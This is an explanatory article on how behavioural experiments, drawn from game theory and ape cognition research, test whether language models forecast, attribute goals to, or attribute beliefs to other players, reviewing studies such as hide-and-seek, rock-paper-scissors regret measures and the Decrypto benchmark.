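# Behavioural tests for whether language models reason about other agents

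## What it means to reason about another player

People now use language models in situations where the result also depends on somebody else's choice, such as haggling over a price, dividing a shared budget or playing a repeated game for points. A model that does well may have worked out what the other party was about to do, or it may have followed a habit that happened to suit the situation. Behavioural tests for other-modelling try to distinguish these two explanations by looking only at what the model does. Other-modelling means choosing an action using some representation of what another player will do, wants or believes. The "tested model" is the language model whose behaviour an experiment examines. Psychologists call the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others "theory of mind", and many of the experiments that researchers now run on language models began as experiments on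 apes or human volunteers.

### A game with two hiding places

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one is exposed to falling rocks, and one has cobras on it. If nobody is chasing the fugitive, he only has to compare the risks. If a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank, the safe bridge is the obvious place for her to wait. That makes it a bad choice for him, but she can work that out too. Game theorists call a situation a game when at least one party, or player, can do its best only by anticipating how the others will respond. Payoffs are numbers that record how good each outcome is for each player.

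In a very simple form of hide-and-seek, the hider goes behind a tree or a wall, and the seeker simultaneously picks one of the two to look behind. The seeker gains 1 for finding the hider and loses 1 otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* describes a version for human volunteers that uses the tree and the wall. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, gave a version with these payoffs to language models, including Qwen2.5 and GPT-5.4.

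| | Hider behind the tree | Hider behind the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker looks behind the tree | seeker +1, hider −1 | seeker −1, hider +1 |
| Seeker looks behind the wall | seeker −1, hider +1 | seeker +1, hider −1 |

A player's best response is the action that earns the most on average, given what it expects the others to do. Suppose the seeker thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the hider is behind the tree. Looking there earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 on average, and looking behind the wall earns −0.4. If the probability is q, looking behind the tree earns 2q − 1 and looking behind the wall earns 1 − 2q. The tree is therefore the best response whenever q is above one half, whether q is 0.51 or 0.99.

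A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could earn more by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because the hider would gain by switching places wherever the two players match, and the seeker would gain by switching wherever they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with even odds. Against a player who does that, either place earns 0 on average, so no change of strategy helps. If a player uses any other odds, the opponent can gain by choosing one place more often. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) point out in *The Social Bayesian Brain* that equilibrium play in this game is the same as choosing at random. It earns an average of 0 against any opponent, and a player can follow it without knowing anything about who the opponent is.

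To average more than zero, a seeker has to find a pattern in how this particular hider plays, and a single round provides no evidence of one. Tests therefore use repeated play, in which the same two players meet many times and each can see what happened before. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a match lasts 50 rounds, and the tested model receives the full list of past moves and payoffs before each choice.

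### Four seekers

In an example game of ten rounds, the seeker looked behind the tree seven times and behind the wall three times. The hider chose the tree six times and the wall four. In the tenth round both chose the wall, so the seeker won. Four different seekers are each given this record and asked for the eleventh move.

One seeker always alternates between the wall and the tree. It last looked behind the wall, so it goes to the tree next, regardless of what the hider did.

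The reward learner repeats choices that have been well rewarded. It keeps no representation of the other player, so it would play the same way if a slot machine took the hider's place. The simplest version, win-stay/lose-switch, repeats a choice that has just won and changes after a loss. If it has just found the hider behind the wall, it looks there again. Versions that are slower to switch keep a running score for each place.

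The move counter predicts the hider's next choice from how often the hider has chosen each place. The hider chose the tree six times out of ten, so the move counter puts the chance of the tree at 0.6 and looks there, which is its best response. Economists call this rule fictitious play.

The second-guesser considers what the hider expects the seeker to do. The hider has seen the seeker go to the tree seven times out of ten and presumably expects the tree again. A hider that wants to escape will therefore choose the wall, so the second-guesser looks there.

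So the habit and the count lead to the tree, while the last reward and the second guess lead to the wall. Anyone who saw only the eleventh move could rule out two of the seekers but could not tell the other two apart.

Second-guessing an opponent can help when the opponent learns. Devaine and colleagues had 26 people, after exclusions, play this game against computer programs, some of which formed beliefs about the participant's own beliefs. Participants beat these programs when the task was presented as hide-and-seek against other players, but lost when it was presented as a choice between two slot machines, with the same options and feedback. Rules that attribute beliefs to the opponent best explained people's choices only in the hide-and-seek version. The participants were evidently able to reason about an opponent, but mostly didn't do so when the task was presented as slot machines.

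### Three grades and the orders of belief

The move counter meets the minimum requirement for other-modelling because it bases its choice on a prediction of what the hider will do, which neither the habit nor the reward learner does. It does only action forecasting, which means predicting another player's next action without attributing goals or beliefs to that player. One could fairly object that this is hardly reasoning about a player, since the move counter treats the hider much as a gambler treats a coin that seems to favour heads.

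Goal attribution is predicting another player's actions from what it stands to gain. Suppose that, before round eleven, the organiser announces that hiding behind the wall now earns the hider 5 extra points, found or not. The hider then gets at least 4 behind the wall and at most 1 behind the tree. A seeker that attributes goals goes to the wall at once. The move counter, still at six to four for the tree, keeps looking there for at least two more rounds. (The reward learner is at the wall already, by luck.)

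Chimpanzees seem to do something like this. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person who had been feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food some metres away, and the chimpanzee rushed there first. The chimpanzee stayed where it was for longer if a call had just come over a walkie-talkie from the same direction, or if somebody had thrown a clipboard that landed short. The person's movement was the same each time, but the likely reason for it differed.

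Belief attribution is predicting another player's actions from what it believes, including what it believes about oneself, as the second-guesser does. Psychologists favour tests in which somebody is mistaken, because beliefs are easiest to tell from facts when they are false. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* describes experiments in which a person tried to open a box that he wrongly believed held his object. The apes chose the box that really held it more often than chance, apparently having worked out what he was after. They might instead have been following a simpler rule of helping anyone who doesn't know where the object is, so the experimenters added a condition in which the person was merely ignorant. The simpler rule predicts the same result in that condition, but the apes chose at chance level.

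A player can have one grade of this ability without the next. According to *The Social Brain Is Not Enough*, David Premack and Guy Woodruff first asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind and answered yes, but ten years later Premack held only that they could attribute perceptions and wants to others, not beliefs.

Researchers also count how many layers of belief lie behind a choice. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls this number the player's order and matches each order to a learning rule. A zero-order player, such as the reward learner, has no beliefs about the opponent. A first-order player has a belief about what the opponent will do, as in fictitious play. A second-order player has a belief about what the opponent believes about the player, as in influence play, which is fictitious play that also allows for the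 effect of the player's own moves on the opponent's next move. More layers are possible ("you think that I think that you think"), and level-k models are one way of counting them.

The orders and the grades measure different things. A seeker that expects the wall because of the 5-point bonus and one that expects the tree because of a count both hold first-order beliefs, but they base them on different evidence. The numbering also varies between papers. Devaine and colleagues use "0-ToM" for a player that already tracks the opponent's past moves, and Xie and colleagues follow them, so their "1-ToM" is roughly a second-order player in the numbering used here.

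Second-order beliefs are useful only when each player can affect the other. *Theory of Mind*, another 2014 paper by the same three researchers, makes the point that what I believe is irrelevant to you if my actions cannot affect your situation. If a hider never looked at the seeker's record, the seeker would gain nothing by guessing what the hider expects.

### Cooperating and modelling a partner

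Cooperation describes what a player does for the joint result, while other-modelling describes how a player arrives at its choice. If the payoffs were changed so that both players gained 1 whenever they ended up in the same place, two players with the habit "always the tree" would cooperate perfectly in every round without representing each other at all. In the original game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so they cannot both gain by cooperating, but modelling the opponent can still improve a player's result.

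The difference between following a habit and forecasting a partner's behaviour matters for models that negotiate, share resources or work in teams. Two agents with the same habit may coordinate smoothly until one of them gets a new partner with a different habit. An agent that forecasts its partner's behaviour may notice the change. Results alone are a poor guide to whether an agent is forecasting or following a habit. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language-model agents bargaining over supply contracts reached agreement 98.9% of the time, which looks like excellent cooperation. But they took about three rounds on average, against 1.25 for a benchmark of ideally rational bargainers, and after the cost of delay they realised 66.2% of the available value, against the benchmark's 96.4%.

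A bad result doesn't show that an agent failed to model the other player, either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, from price to warranty, and a replication used DeepSeek-R1. In some conditions, an agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The agents picked up these priorities early and mentioned them in their written reasoning. Yet when only the seller had a list, it often gave the buyer what the buyer wanted, and it ended up worse off, and the buyer better off, than when neither side had one.

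### Why test behaviour

A behavioural test uses a player's actions in situations the experimenter has arranged to infer how the player chooses. Experimenters use such tests instead of asking the model, which would be easier, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match what drives its choices. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a match between the two as a crucial assumption behind any attempt to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

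Looking inside the model runs into a different difficulty, because a model can encode information about another player and still make poor use of it when choosing a move. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to read the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as they played games with hidden information. In four of five comparisons, the probes recovered hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or secret card, more accurately than the models reported them when asked. But the models would have earned higher payoffs in about 95% of games by acting on what the probes recovered. Other-modelling, as defined above, requires the model to use its representation of the other player in making its choice, so finding that representation is not enough to establish it.

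Actions are also imperfect evidence that a player has reasoned about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calling an action chosen does not imply deliberation, since what looks like rational play may be a disposition built in by natural or cultural selection. This matters little to many economists, who want to predict the action, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know whether the player considered the other player. Even the seeker that seems to second-guess the hider may have only noticed that this hider tends to avoid whichever place the seeker has looked behind more often.

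Scores alone don't show whether a player is reasoning about another's mind, as Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) found in *Reading wild minds*, a study of 39 primates from seven species. A familiar keeper hid fruit in one of two hands, following a computer's instructions. The animals did reasonably well when the keeper favoured one hand 65% of the time, but tended to lose when the program learned from their choices. Simple learners with no idea of the keeper's mind would be expected to do worse against such programs. So would an animal that attributed beliefs to the keeper but thought he was trying to feed it, and therefore kept choosing the same hand to make his job easier. Because the two accounts predict similar scores, the researchers analysed the order of the choices, trial by trial, and concluded that the animals had at most a precursor of human theory of mind.

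If a language model plays the seeker, the problem is still to determine when the actions alone show which of the four seekers is playing.

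## Why the same actions can come from different reasoning

A decision rule turns a situation, including the record of earlier rounds, into an action or into odds over several actions. Two rules are observationally equivalent if they produce the same actions in every situation tested. In the ten-round example, the seeker that alternates and the seeker that counts the hider's moves both go to the tree next, so they are equivalent in a test that stops at round eleven. A twelfth round would separate them, because the alternating seeker would go to the wall and the counting seeker would stay at the tree. A test design identifies a decision rule when no rival rule under consideration would produce the same actions throughout the test.

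In some games, different reasoning leads to the same action, so more data doesn't always show which reasoning a model used. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example based on a bargaining game that other researchers had used to measure how deeply language models reason. Two players each claim part of a pool, and they receive what they claimed only if the pool covers both claims. Suppose the pool is ten coins, and a player who doesn't think about the other player claims six. A player who expects a claim of six will claim the remaining four, and one who expects a claim of four will claim six. A claim of six can therefore come from no reasoning about the other player or from two steps of it, and the same overlap occurs whatever amount the non-reasoning player claims.

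### Counting moves and keeping score

Only the move counter forecasts, but whether its choices eventually differ from the reward learner's depends on what the reward learner gives credit to. The simplest kind of reward learner credits only the place where it looked. A more thorough kind, the scorekeeper, credits both places after every round with what looking there would have earned, and keeps an average for each. It doesn't need to treat the hider as a player, because it could get the same kind of information from two slot machines that both displayed their results after every pull.

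Write u(a, b) for the seeker's payoff when it looks behind a and the hider is behind b. In n rounds, the hider has chosen the tree m times and the wall n − m times, and b₁, b₂, …, bₙ are its choices in order. The two rules value looking behind a as follows:

Move counter: (m/n) × u(a, tree) + ((n − m)/n) × u(a, wall)

Scorekeeper: [u(a, b₁) + u(a, b₂) + … + u(a, bₙ)] / n

Of the n terms in the scorekeeper's sum, m equal u(a, tree) and n − m equal u(a, wall), so the two values are the same.

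Suppose the hider has gone behind the tree in seven rounds out of ten, with the original payoffs. The move counter estimates the chance of the tree at 0.7, so it values looking there at 0.4 and looking behind the wall at −0.4, as worked out earlier. The scorekeeper adds seven wins and three losses for the tree and divides by ten, which also gives 0.4, and its average for the wall is −0.4. The two rules' values will still match after every later round, and they would match with any number of hiding places and any fixed payoffs. If both rules choose the place with the highest value, they will keep making the same choices however many rounds are played.

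The proof assumes that both rules weight all past rounds equally. If only the scorekeeper weighted older rounds less, the two rules could produce different actions. They would match again if the move counter reduced the weight of older rounds at the same rate.

*Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) builds a well-known model of learning in repeated games on this relation. Each action has an "attraction", a number that changes with experience and determines how likely the player is to choose that action. One parameter, δ, sets how much credit an action gets for what it would have earned in rounds when the player did something else. If δ is 0, only payoffs actually received count. If it is 1, forgone payoffs count in full, and with suitable values for the other parameters the model becomes a version of fictitious play that can give older rounds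 less weight. In three sets of experimental data, Camerer and Ho generally rejected both pure reward learning and pure belief learning in favour of a mixture of the two. A high δ doesn't show that a player was forecasting, because the scorekeeper has a δ of 1 and doesn't forecast anything.

The simplest reward learner is easier to tell apart from the other two. Suppose that in the same ten rounds it looked behind the wall only twice and found the hider both times, for an average of 1. It looked behind the tree eight times and won seven, for an average of 0.75. It will look behind the wall next, while the move counter and the scorekeeper will both look behind the tree.

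### Changing what a match pays

The proof also holds only if the payoffs are fixed, and an experimenter can change them. Before round eleven, the organiser announces that finding the hider behind the wall will now earn the seeker 5 points instead of 1. The move counter keeps its forecast and recalculates the expected payoffs. The wall is now worth 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 5 = 0.8, against 0.4 for the tree, so it looks behind the wall at once. The scorekeeper has stored only its average payoffs, 0.4 for the tree and −0.4 for the wall, and it stays with the tree because the announcement doesn't change them.

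It won't stay there forever. If the hider keeps choosing the tree seven times in ten, the wall's average catches up after about twenty more rounds. The first choice after the announcement is therefore the useful evidence, because averaging over the next fifty rounds would mix forecasting with learning.

The test depends on an exclusion restriction, an assumption that a certain change in the game can affect a player's action only if that player reasons in a certain way. Here, the assumption is that news of a payoff can alter the first choice only through a forecast. This is true of the scorekeeper but may not be true of a language model, which receives the announcement as text and might go to the wall just because the biggest number in the prompt is attached to the wall.

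Varying the size of the prize would expose a player like that. When the hider has chosen the tree seven times in ten, the wall becomes the better choice only if a match there is worth more than about 3.7 points. A forecaster should choose the tree when a match at the wall is worth 3 points and the wall when it is worth 4, whereas a player drawn to big numbers would probably choose the wall both times. The threshold falls to 2 points if the hider has chosen the tree six times in ten, and rises to 7 if the hider has done so eight times. A rule that used only the payoffs, or only the record, could not switch at the right point in all three cases.

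A scorekeeper that stored how often each place would have won, instead of the score it would have earned, would pass even this version of the test. But those win rates are the same as the hider's move frequencies, so it seems fair to call that player a forecaster.

### The hider could be the weather

Passing the payoff-change test is evidence only that a model forecasts actions. Suppose a gardener has counted three frosts in ten nights and hears that a frost-proof crop will now pay five times as much. She can do the same calculation as the move counter to decide what to plant, and this gives no reason to think she attributes a mind to the frost.

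To test for goal attribution, the experimenter changes only the other player's payoffs. For example, the hider got a 5-point bonus for hiding behind the wall, whether or not it was found. The bonus didn't change the hider's past moves or the seeker's own payoffs, so if the seeker immediately switches to searching behind the wall, that can't be from counting the hider's past moves or tracking its own score.

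The words "found or not" help to exclude the explanation that the seeker looks behind the wall because it cares about the hider's payoff as well as its own. The hider collects the same bonus wherever the seeker looks, so adding a share of the hider's payoff to its own would give the seeker no new reason to look there. A language model might still look behind the wall because the announcement mentions it. Reversing the roles would reveal this. If the tested model is the hider and the seeker gets the bonus for looking behind the wall, a model that attributes goals should hide behind the tree.

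Testing belief attribution requires an opponent that acts on what it expects the tested player to do. Suppose the seeker looked behind the tree in the first seven rounds and behind the wall in the last three. The organiser tells the seeker that the hider, who studies the seeker's habits, has seen only the last three rounds. The hider presumably expects the wall and will choose the tree, so the seeker should look behind the tree. If the only change were that the hider had seen all ten rounds, it would expect the tree and choose the wall.

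Beating such a hider over many rounds would be weaker evidence, because a seeker could learn the hider's habits from the results of earlier rounds alone. The seeker's play might then resemble influence play.

### A table that reproduces any player

A more general argument suggests that no test of this kind can ever be final. It has four premises.

1. Any record of play is finite. It contains a limited number of situations and what the player did in each.
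2. For any such record, somebody could draw up a response table with one row for each situation, listing the action the player took. If the player acted at random, the row lists the odds.
3. A player that looks up its situation in the table and does what it finds there has no representation of the other player.
4. That player would produce the same actions as the record.

A record of play, however long, cannot rule out every explanation in which the model does not reason about other agents. A test can only distinguish a decision rule from the specific alternatives its designers list.

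The argument only requires a table that covers one match, which for 50 rounds of hide-and-seek means 50 rows. A table that covered every possible 50-round match would be too large for any real player to store. It would need about 4 × 10²⁹ rows, because each round can end in four ways and every sequence of earlier rounds needs its own row.

One objection to the third premise is that whoever filled in the rows may have thought hard about the other player. But following the rows doesn't require repeating that thinking. Similarly, a language model can repeat a textbook's solution to a game without reasoning about the other player, much as a student can copy out a correct proof without proving anything.

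Another reply is that a table fails when the game changes. If the organiser announces that a match behind the wall pays 5, the old table has no row for the new situation, but the move counter still works. This is a good reason to use new games, but it doesn't defeat the argument, because once the new game is over, a longer table can cover both games. The reply does show that a rival explanation must make its predictions in advance. A table extended after the event predicts nothing, and the same trick could protect any theory from any result. A rule such as "go where the biggest number is" does predict what will happen in the next game, and that prediction can be wrong.

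The experimenter lists the rival explanations, works out what each predicts for a game that hasn't yet been played, and chooses the game so that these predictions differ from those of other-modelling. The result depends on how good the list is. Researchers have applied this idea to level-k models with ring games, designed so that each depth of reasoning produces a different action. Sohail and colleagues point out that identical choices by humans and language models need not come from the same process.

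### The same dispute about apes

Psychologists had this argument about chimpanzees long before anyone tested a language model. In a 2001 experiment that Heyes (2015) reviews in *Animal mindreading*, a low-ranking chimpanzee watched a person hide food while a dominant rival was behind a door on the other side of the enclosure. The low-ranking chimpanzee was apparently more willing to go for the food if the rival's door had been closed while the person hid it. Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, whose group ran the experiment, later reviewed work of this kind and asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In a broad sense, their answer was "a definite yes" (quoted in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*), but they doubted that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

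Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued in a 2007 article that evidence for theory of mind in animals is lacking. Sceptics like them point out that a chimpanzee could choose by following a rule about behaviour, such as that a rival who was visible when the food was hidden usually gets it, without any idea of what the rival had seen. Following this rule and reasoning about what the rival saw lead to the same choices, for much the same reason as the move counter and the scorekeeper do. What a rival has seen depends on where it was and which way it was facing, so an animal can predict what the rival will do directly from those visible facts.

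Changing the visible cues after training can help show whether an animal is reasoning about what others see or following a learned rule, but the animal may learn a new rule during the test. In a 1990 experiment that Heyes describes, chimpanzees learned to take advice from a trainer who had been in the room when food was hidden rather than one who had been outside. The experimenters then kept both trainers in the room but put a bag over one trainer's head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees preferred the trainer who could see. But a later analysis showed that they had performed at chance in the first five trials, so they had probably learned a new rule about bags during the test.

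Heyes proposed a stricter design in 1998, which became known as the goggles test. An animal first tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside except for their rim colour. One pair is transparent to the wearer and the other is opaque. The animal then meets two people, each wearing one pair, and can beg for food from either. It has never watched anybody else wear the goggles, so it has had no chance to learn how people behave in them. If it prefers the person who can see, it has presumably drawn on its own experience of seeing through that pair.

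Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, tried two versions of this on chimpanzees. In one, a person held a mask in front of her face and turned towards an object. The 25 chimpanzees looked in the same direction in about 60% of trials, whether they had experienced the mask as see-through or as opaque. In the other, chimpanzees competed with a person for food in two boxes. While the lids were open, the chimpanzees could see through one of them. Once closed, both lids looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the person opposite could still see through that one. She pulled the food away if she saw a hand reaching in.

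Eighteen chimpanzees chose the box with the truly opaque lid about 56% of the time, significantly above chance. Their preference didn't grow over the trials, so they probably weren't learning it from the results. The preference disappeared in a control condition with one opaque and one plainly transparent lid, in which the person left the room before the chimpanzee chose. The effect is small, but the rule about visible rivals doesn't explain it.

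Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the goggles test with a test of false belief. They introduced 47 apes to a cloth barrier that was see-through from close up for one group and opaque for the other. Both groups then watched a video of a similar scene, in which a man saw somebody hide an object in one of two boxes and then went behind the barrier. While he was there, the object was moved to the other box and then taken away. When he came back and reached between the boxes, the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object, while the other group showed no preference.

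Everyone saw the same video, so the rule that people search where they last saw something can't by itself explain the difference. The evidence is still limited, because only 30 of the apes looked at either box during the reach, and the groups didn't differ in which box they looked at first.

Dogs have so far not shown that they use their own experience of a barrier to judge what someone else can see. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, tested 92 pet dogs with two tunnels, one with a transparent screen and one with an opaque screen. In the first experiment, 23 of 32 dogs went straight to the transparent tunnel when they wanted to watch a person on the far side, so they had evidently learned which was which. But they didn't follow the person's gaze more often through the transparent screen, and in a second task they didn't prefer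 to steal food where the opaque screen hid them. Given the dogs' tunnel choices, forgetting the screens is an unlikely explanation for these results.

The philosopher Robert Lurz and the psychologist Josef Perner suggested another way an animal might pass the goggles test. It might learn only that a particular barrier does or doesn't block a line between eyes and objects, and then apply a rule about how others behave when such a line is clear. Kano and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out, but add that such an animal would still be applying what it had learned about its own sight to somebody else.

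Heyes replies that the evidence in any science always fits more than one theory, and that a rival theory needs further support to be taken seriously. She asks for independent evidence that animals think about transparency in the way Lurz describes, or for a practicable experiment that could provide it. The same requirement is a sensible answer to the response table, since anyone can invent a table that fits the behaviour, but few such tables have anything else in their favour.

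The condition also admits rival explanations that common sense would miss. In one experiment, people took longer to count the dots on a screen when a human figure in the picture faced only some of them, as though they couldn't help taking in the figure's view. But the effect was just as strong with an arrow in place of the figure, so the figure may only have directed people's attention. Psychologists already knew that arrows do this automatically, which means the explanation had support before anyone applied it to this experiment.

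### Rivals for a language model

By that standard, five explanations are worth considering whenever a language model appears to be modelling another player.

| Rival | How it can look like other-modelling | A change that helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A fixed way of playing happens to suit this opponent | Rename and reorder the options, or bring in an opponent whom the habit doesn't suit |
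| Reward learning | Trial and error arrives at the best response | Announce a new payoff and look only at the next choice |
| Memorised answers | The model recognises a published game and repeats its solution | Change the payoffs so that the published solution is wrong |
| Concern for others' payoffs | Generosity looks like an expectation of being repaid | Take away the other player's chance to respond |
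| Noise | A random choice is sometimes the predicted one | Repeat the same decision in many fresh runs |

A language model can choose a move out of habit because of the move's name, without reasoning about the other player. Language models have shown a bias when they play rock-paper-scissors with the usual names, so Sohail and colleagues called the moves J, Q and Z when they tested DeepSeek and GPT-5 in 2025. Renaming the moves doesn't remove a preference for whichever is listed first, so their order should vary too.

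Memorisation is a much more serious alternative explanation for a language model's answers than for a chimpanzee's choices, because decades of published work on the standard games have very probably gone into the model's training text. Zhang and Sarkar cite two 2026 papers that tested for it. In one, models did far worse when randomly generated payoffs replaced well-known games. In the other, models kept playing the familiar strategy after a change in payoffs had moved the equilibrium. The second result is stronger evidence of recall, because the models gave the answer that was right for the original game, whereas the low scores in the first could simply mean that the unfamiliar games were harder.

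Concern for others matters most in games where both players can gain. Suppose a model gives up 1 point so that its partner receives 3. If the partner moves next, the model may expect something in return. If the model still gives up the point when the partner has no further move, that expectation can't be the reason. The model may care about the partner's payoff, or it may have a habit of sharing. Increasing the number of points the model gives up, or reducing the number the partner receives, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

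Noise can produce a false success, since a model that picks between two places at random will pass a single payoff-change test half the time. It can also make a model fail when it did forecast the other agent's move. Under the logit rule, a common model of imperfect choice, the better option is only more likely to be chosen, with odds that depend on the difference in value. With one moderate setting of the rule, a move counter that values the wall at 0.8 and the tree at 0.4 looks behind the wall about 60% of the time. A scorekeeper with its old averages does so about 31% of the time, so one choice is very weak evidence of which of them is playing. In 40 fresh runs, each stopped after the first choice, the move counter would go to the wall about 24 times and the scorekeeper about 12.

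## Theory-of-mind questions and tests that require acting on the answer

### Where will Sally look?

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, somebody moves the marble to a box. Where will she look for it when she comes back? The correct answer is the basket, because she doesn't know about the move. Somebody who thinks only about where the marble is will say the box. Psychologists call this a false-belief task. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), typically developing children acquire theory of mind between the ages of three and seven. The task also works as a short written story, so researchers could give it to language models almost unchanged.

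*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early models did well on such stories. In 2023 Michal Kosinski, who had tested OpenAI's GPT models, suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. That same year, Tomer Ullman made trivial changes to the stories, and GPT-3.5 began to fail. If the basket and the box are made of glass, for instance, Sally can see the marble as soon as she walks in, so the right answer is the box, but a model that has memorised the original story will still say the basket.

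Memorisation may not explain all of these failures. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which many of the errors disappeared once the researchers stated the physical consequences of each alteration. Some models had apparently failed to work out what Sally could see, which is a different mistake from ignoring what she believes.

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests models with harder questions about conversations in which some participants lack information that others have. It uses several types of question that require the same reasoning about who knows what, so a model with only a partial grasp of the conversation would give inconsistent answers. The best models of 2023 did significantly worse than people, even with step-by-step reasoning.

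Scores on the classic questions are now high. GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks in one large 2024 comparison, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) concludes that models trained to reason at length are more robust to changes in the questions. But Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, found that high scores on fixed questions didn't carry over to a dialogue game in which two players with different information had to coordinate, which only frontier models managed to do.

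Moore and colleagues point out that a model could answer correctly about Sally without attributing a belief to her, by using the simpler rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Sceptics raised the same objection to the chimpanzee experiments. The question also only requires the model to make a prediction about somebody in a story, not to act on it.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

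Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they test only whether a model can predict another player's behaviour. They call this ability literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that player functional theory of mind. People who can predict what another player will do can usually be trusted to adapt to it, but it isn't safe to assume this of a language model.

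Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured adaptation by regret, the difference between what the best possible play against that partner would have earned and what the model did earn:

Regret per round = [(r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r₁₀₀* − r₁₀₀)] / 100

Here r is the model's payoff in a round and r* is the payoff from the best play. A model that chose at random would average 0 points when it could have had 1, so its regret would be 1 per round. The researchers also asked each model to predict the partner's moves, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had always played the best response to its predictions.

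| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had best-responded to its own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

LLaMA-2 predicted almost every move but still played about as badly as a random player. Its predictions are weak evidence that it reasons about another agent, since a program that only continues text would also follow "rock, rock, rock" with another "rock". The versions of LLaMA-2 that were not trained to follow instructions predicted moves better than those that were.

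One could object that the models did form a forecast but planned badly with it. Riemer and colleagues told LLaMA-3 70B which move the partner was about to make, so that it had nothing left to predict. It still lost 0.24 points per round, no better than the 0.21 it lost when it reasoned step by step without being told. In two other games its regret was also several times that of the simple learning program. A missing forecast can't explain these losses, so the objection holds. Riemer and colleagues would reply that a forecast is of little use if the model can't act on it.

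Good play is just as hard to interpret. The simple learning program in the table learns how well each action pays after each combination of previous moves. A separate counter makes its predictions, which the program doesn't use to choose actions. Nearly all the language models did worse than this program. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define functional theory of mind by what a player achieves and don't require it to have a model of its partner. But a player could reach low regret against a partner that never changes through trial and error, so low regret in that case doesn't show that the player is modelling its partner.

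In one of their games, the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects would have no regret against a partner that always makes the same move, even without trial and error. Each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns 10 instead of 8 against a partner that always cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 against one that always defects.

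Results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a small model trained to reason, show why the choice of partner matters. It played rock-paper-scissors almost perfectly against the fixed partners, although it predicted their moves correctly only 63.7% of the time. Its regret rose to 0.91 against partners that play tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. The best reply to such a partner in rock-paper-scissors is always to choose whatever beats one's own previous move. The model did very well against tit-for-tat in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players earn 10 and 7 points for choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. A player can do well there by repeatedly choosing its own favourite, because the partner will soon copy it.

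### Hints with an eavesdropper

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) adapts the board game Decrypto for language models. Two partners, Alice and Bob, share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane, which their opponent, Eve, doesn't know. Each turn, Alice draws a secret three-digit code, say 2-3-4, and gives a hint for each digit that both Bob and Eve hear, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve each guess the code, and then everyone sees it. Once Eve has heard both "lightning" and "Zeus" as hints for the third keyword, she can guess that it has something to do with storms. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrongly twice or Eve guesses correctly twice, and they win if they last eight turns.

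Alice therefore has to choose hints that Bob will understand and Eve won't. Lupu and colleagues prove that Bob has to consider what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs to play optimally, but a team can still play well without this reasoning. The researchers wrote two programs that only measure how similar words are in meaning, and teams of these programs did better than teams of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o or a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The programs didn't have to reason about each other because they had the same strategy and similar word associations. When a person wrote the hints and one of the programs played Bob, it lost all ten games.

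Results with an unfamiliar human partner are therefore more informative. Human Bobs won four of those ten games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, won 17% on average over repeated runs, and no other model won more than 7%. A high score would rule out a strategy shared only by copies of the same program. It would also support at least action forecasting, since Bob has to anticipate how this Alice uses words. It wouldn't show that Bob had thought about Eve, because he might associate words in the same way as most people.

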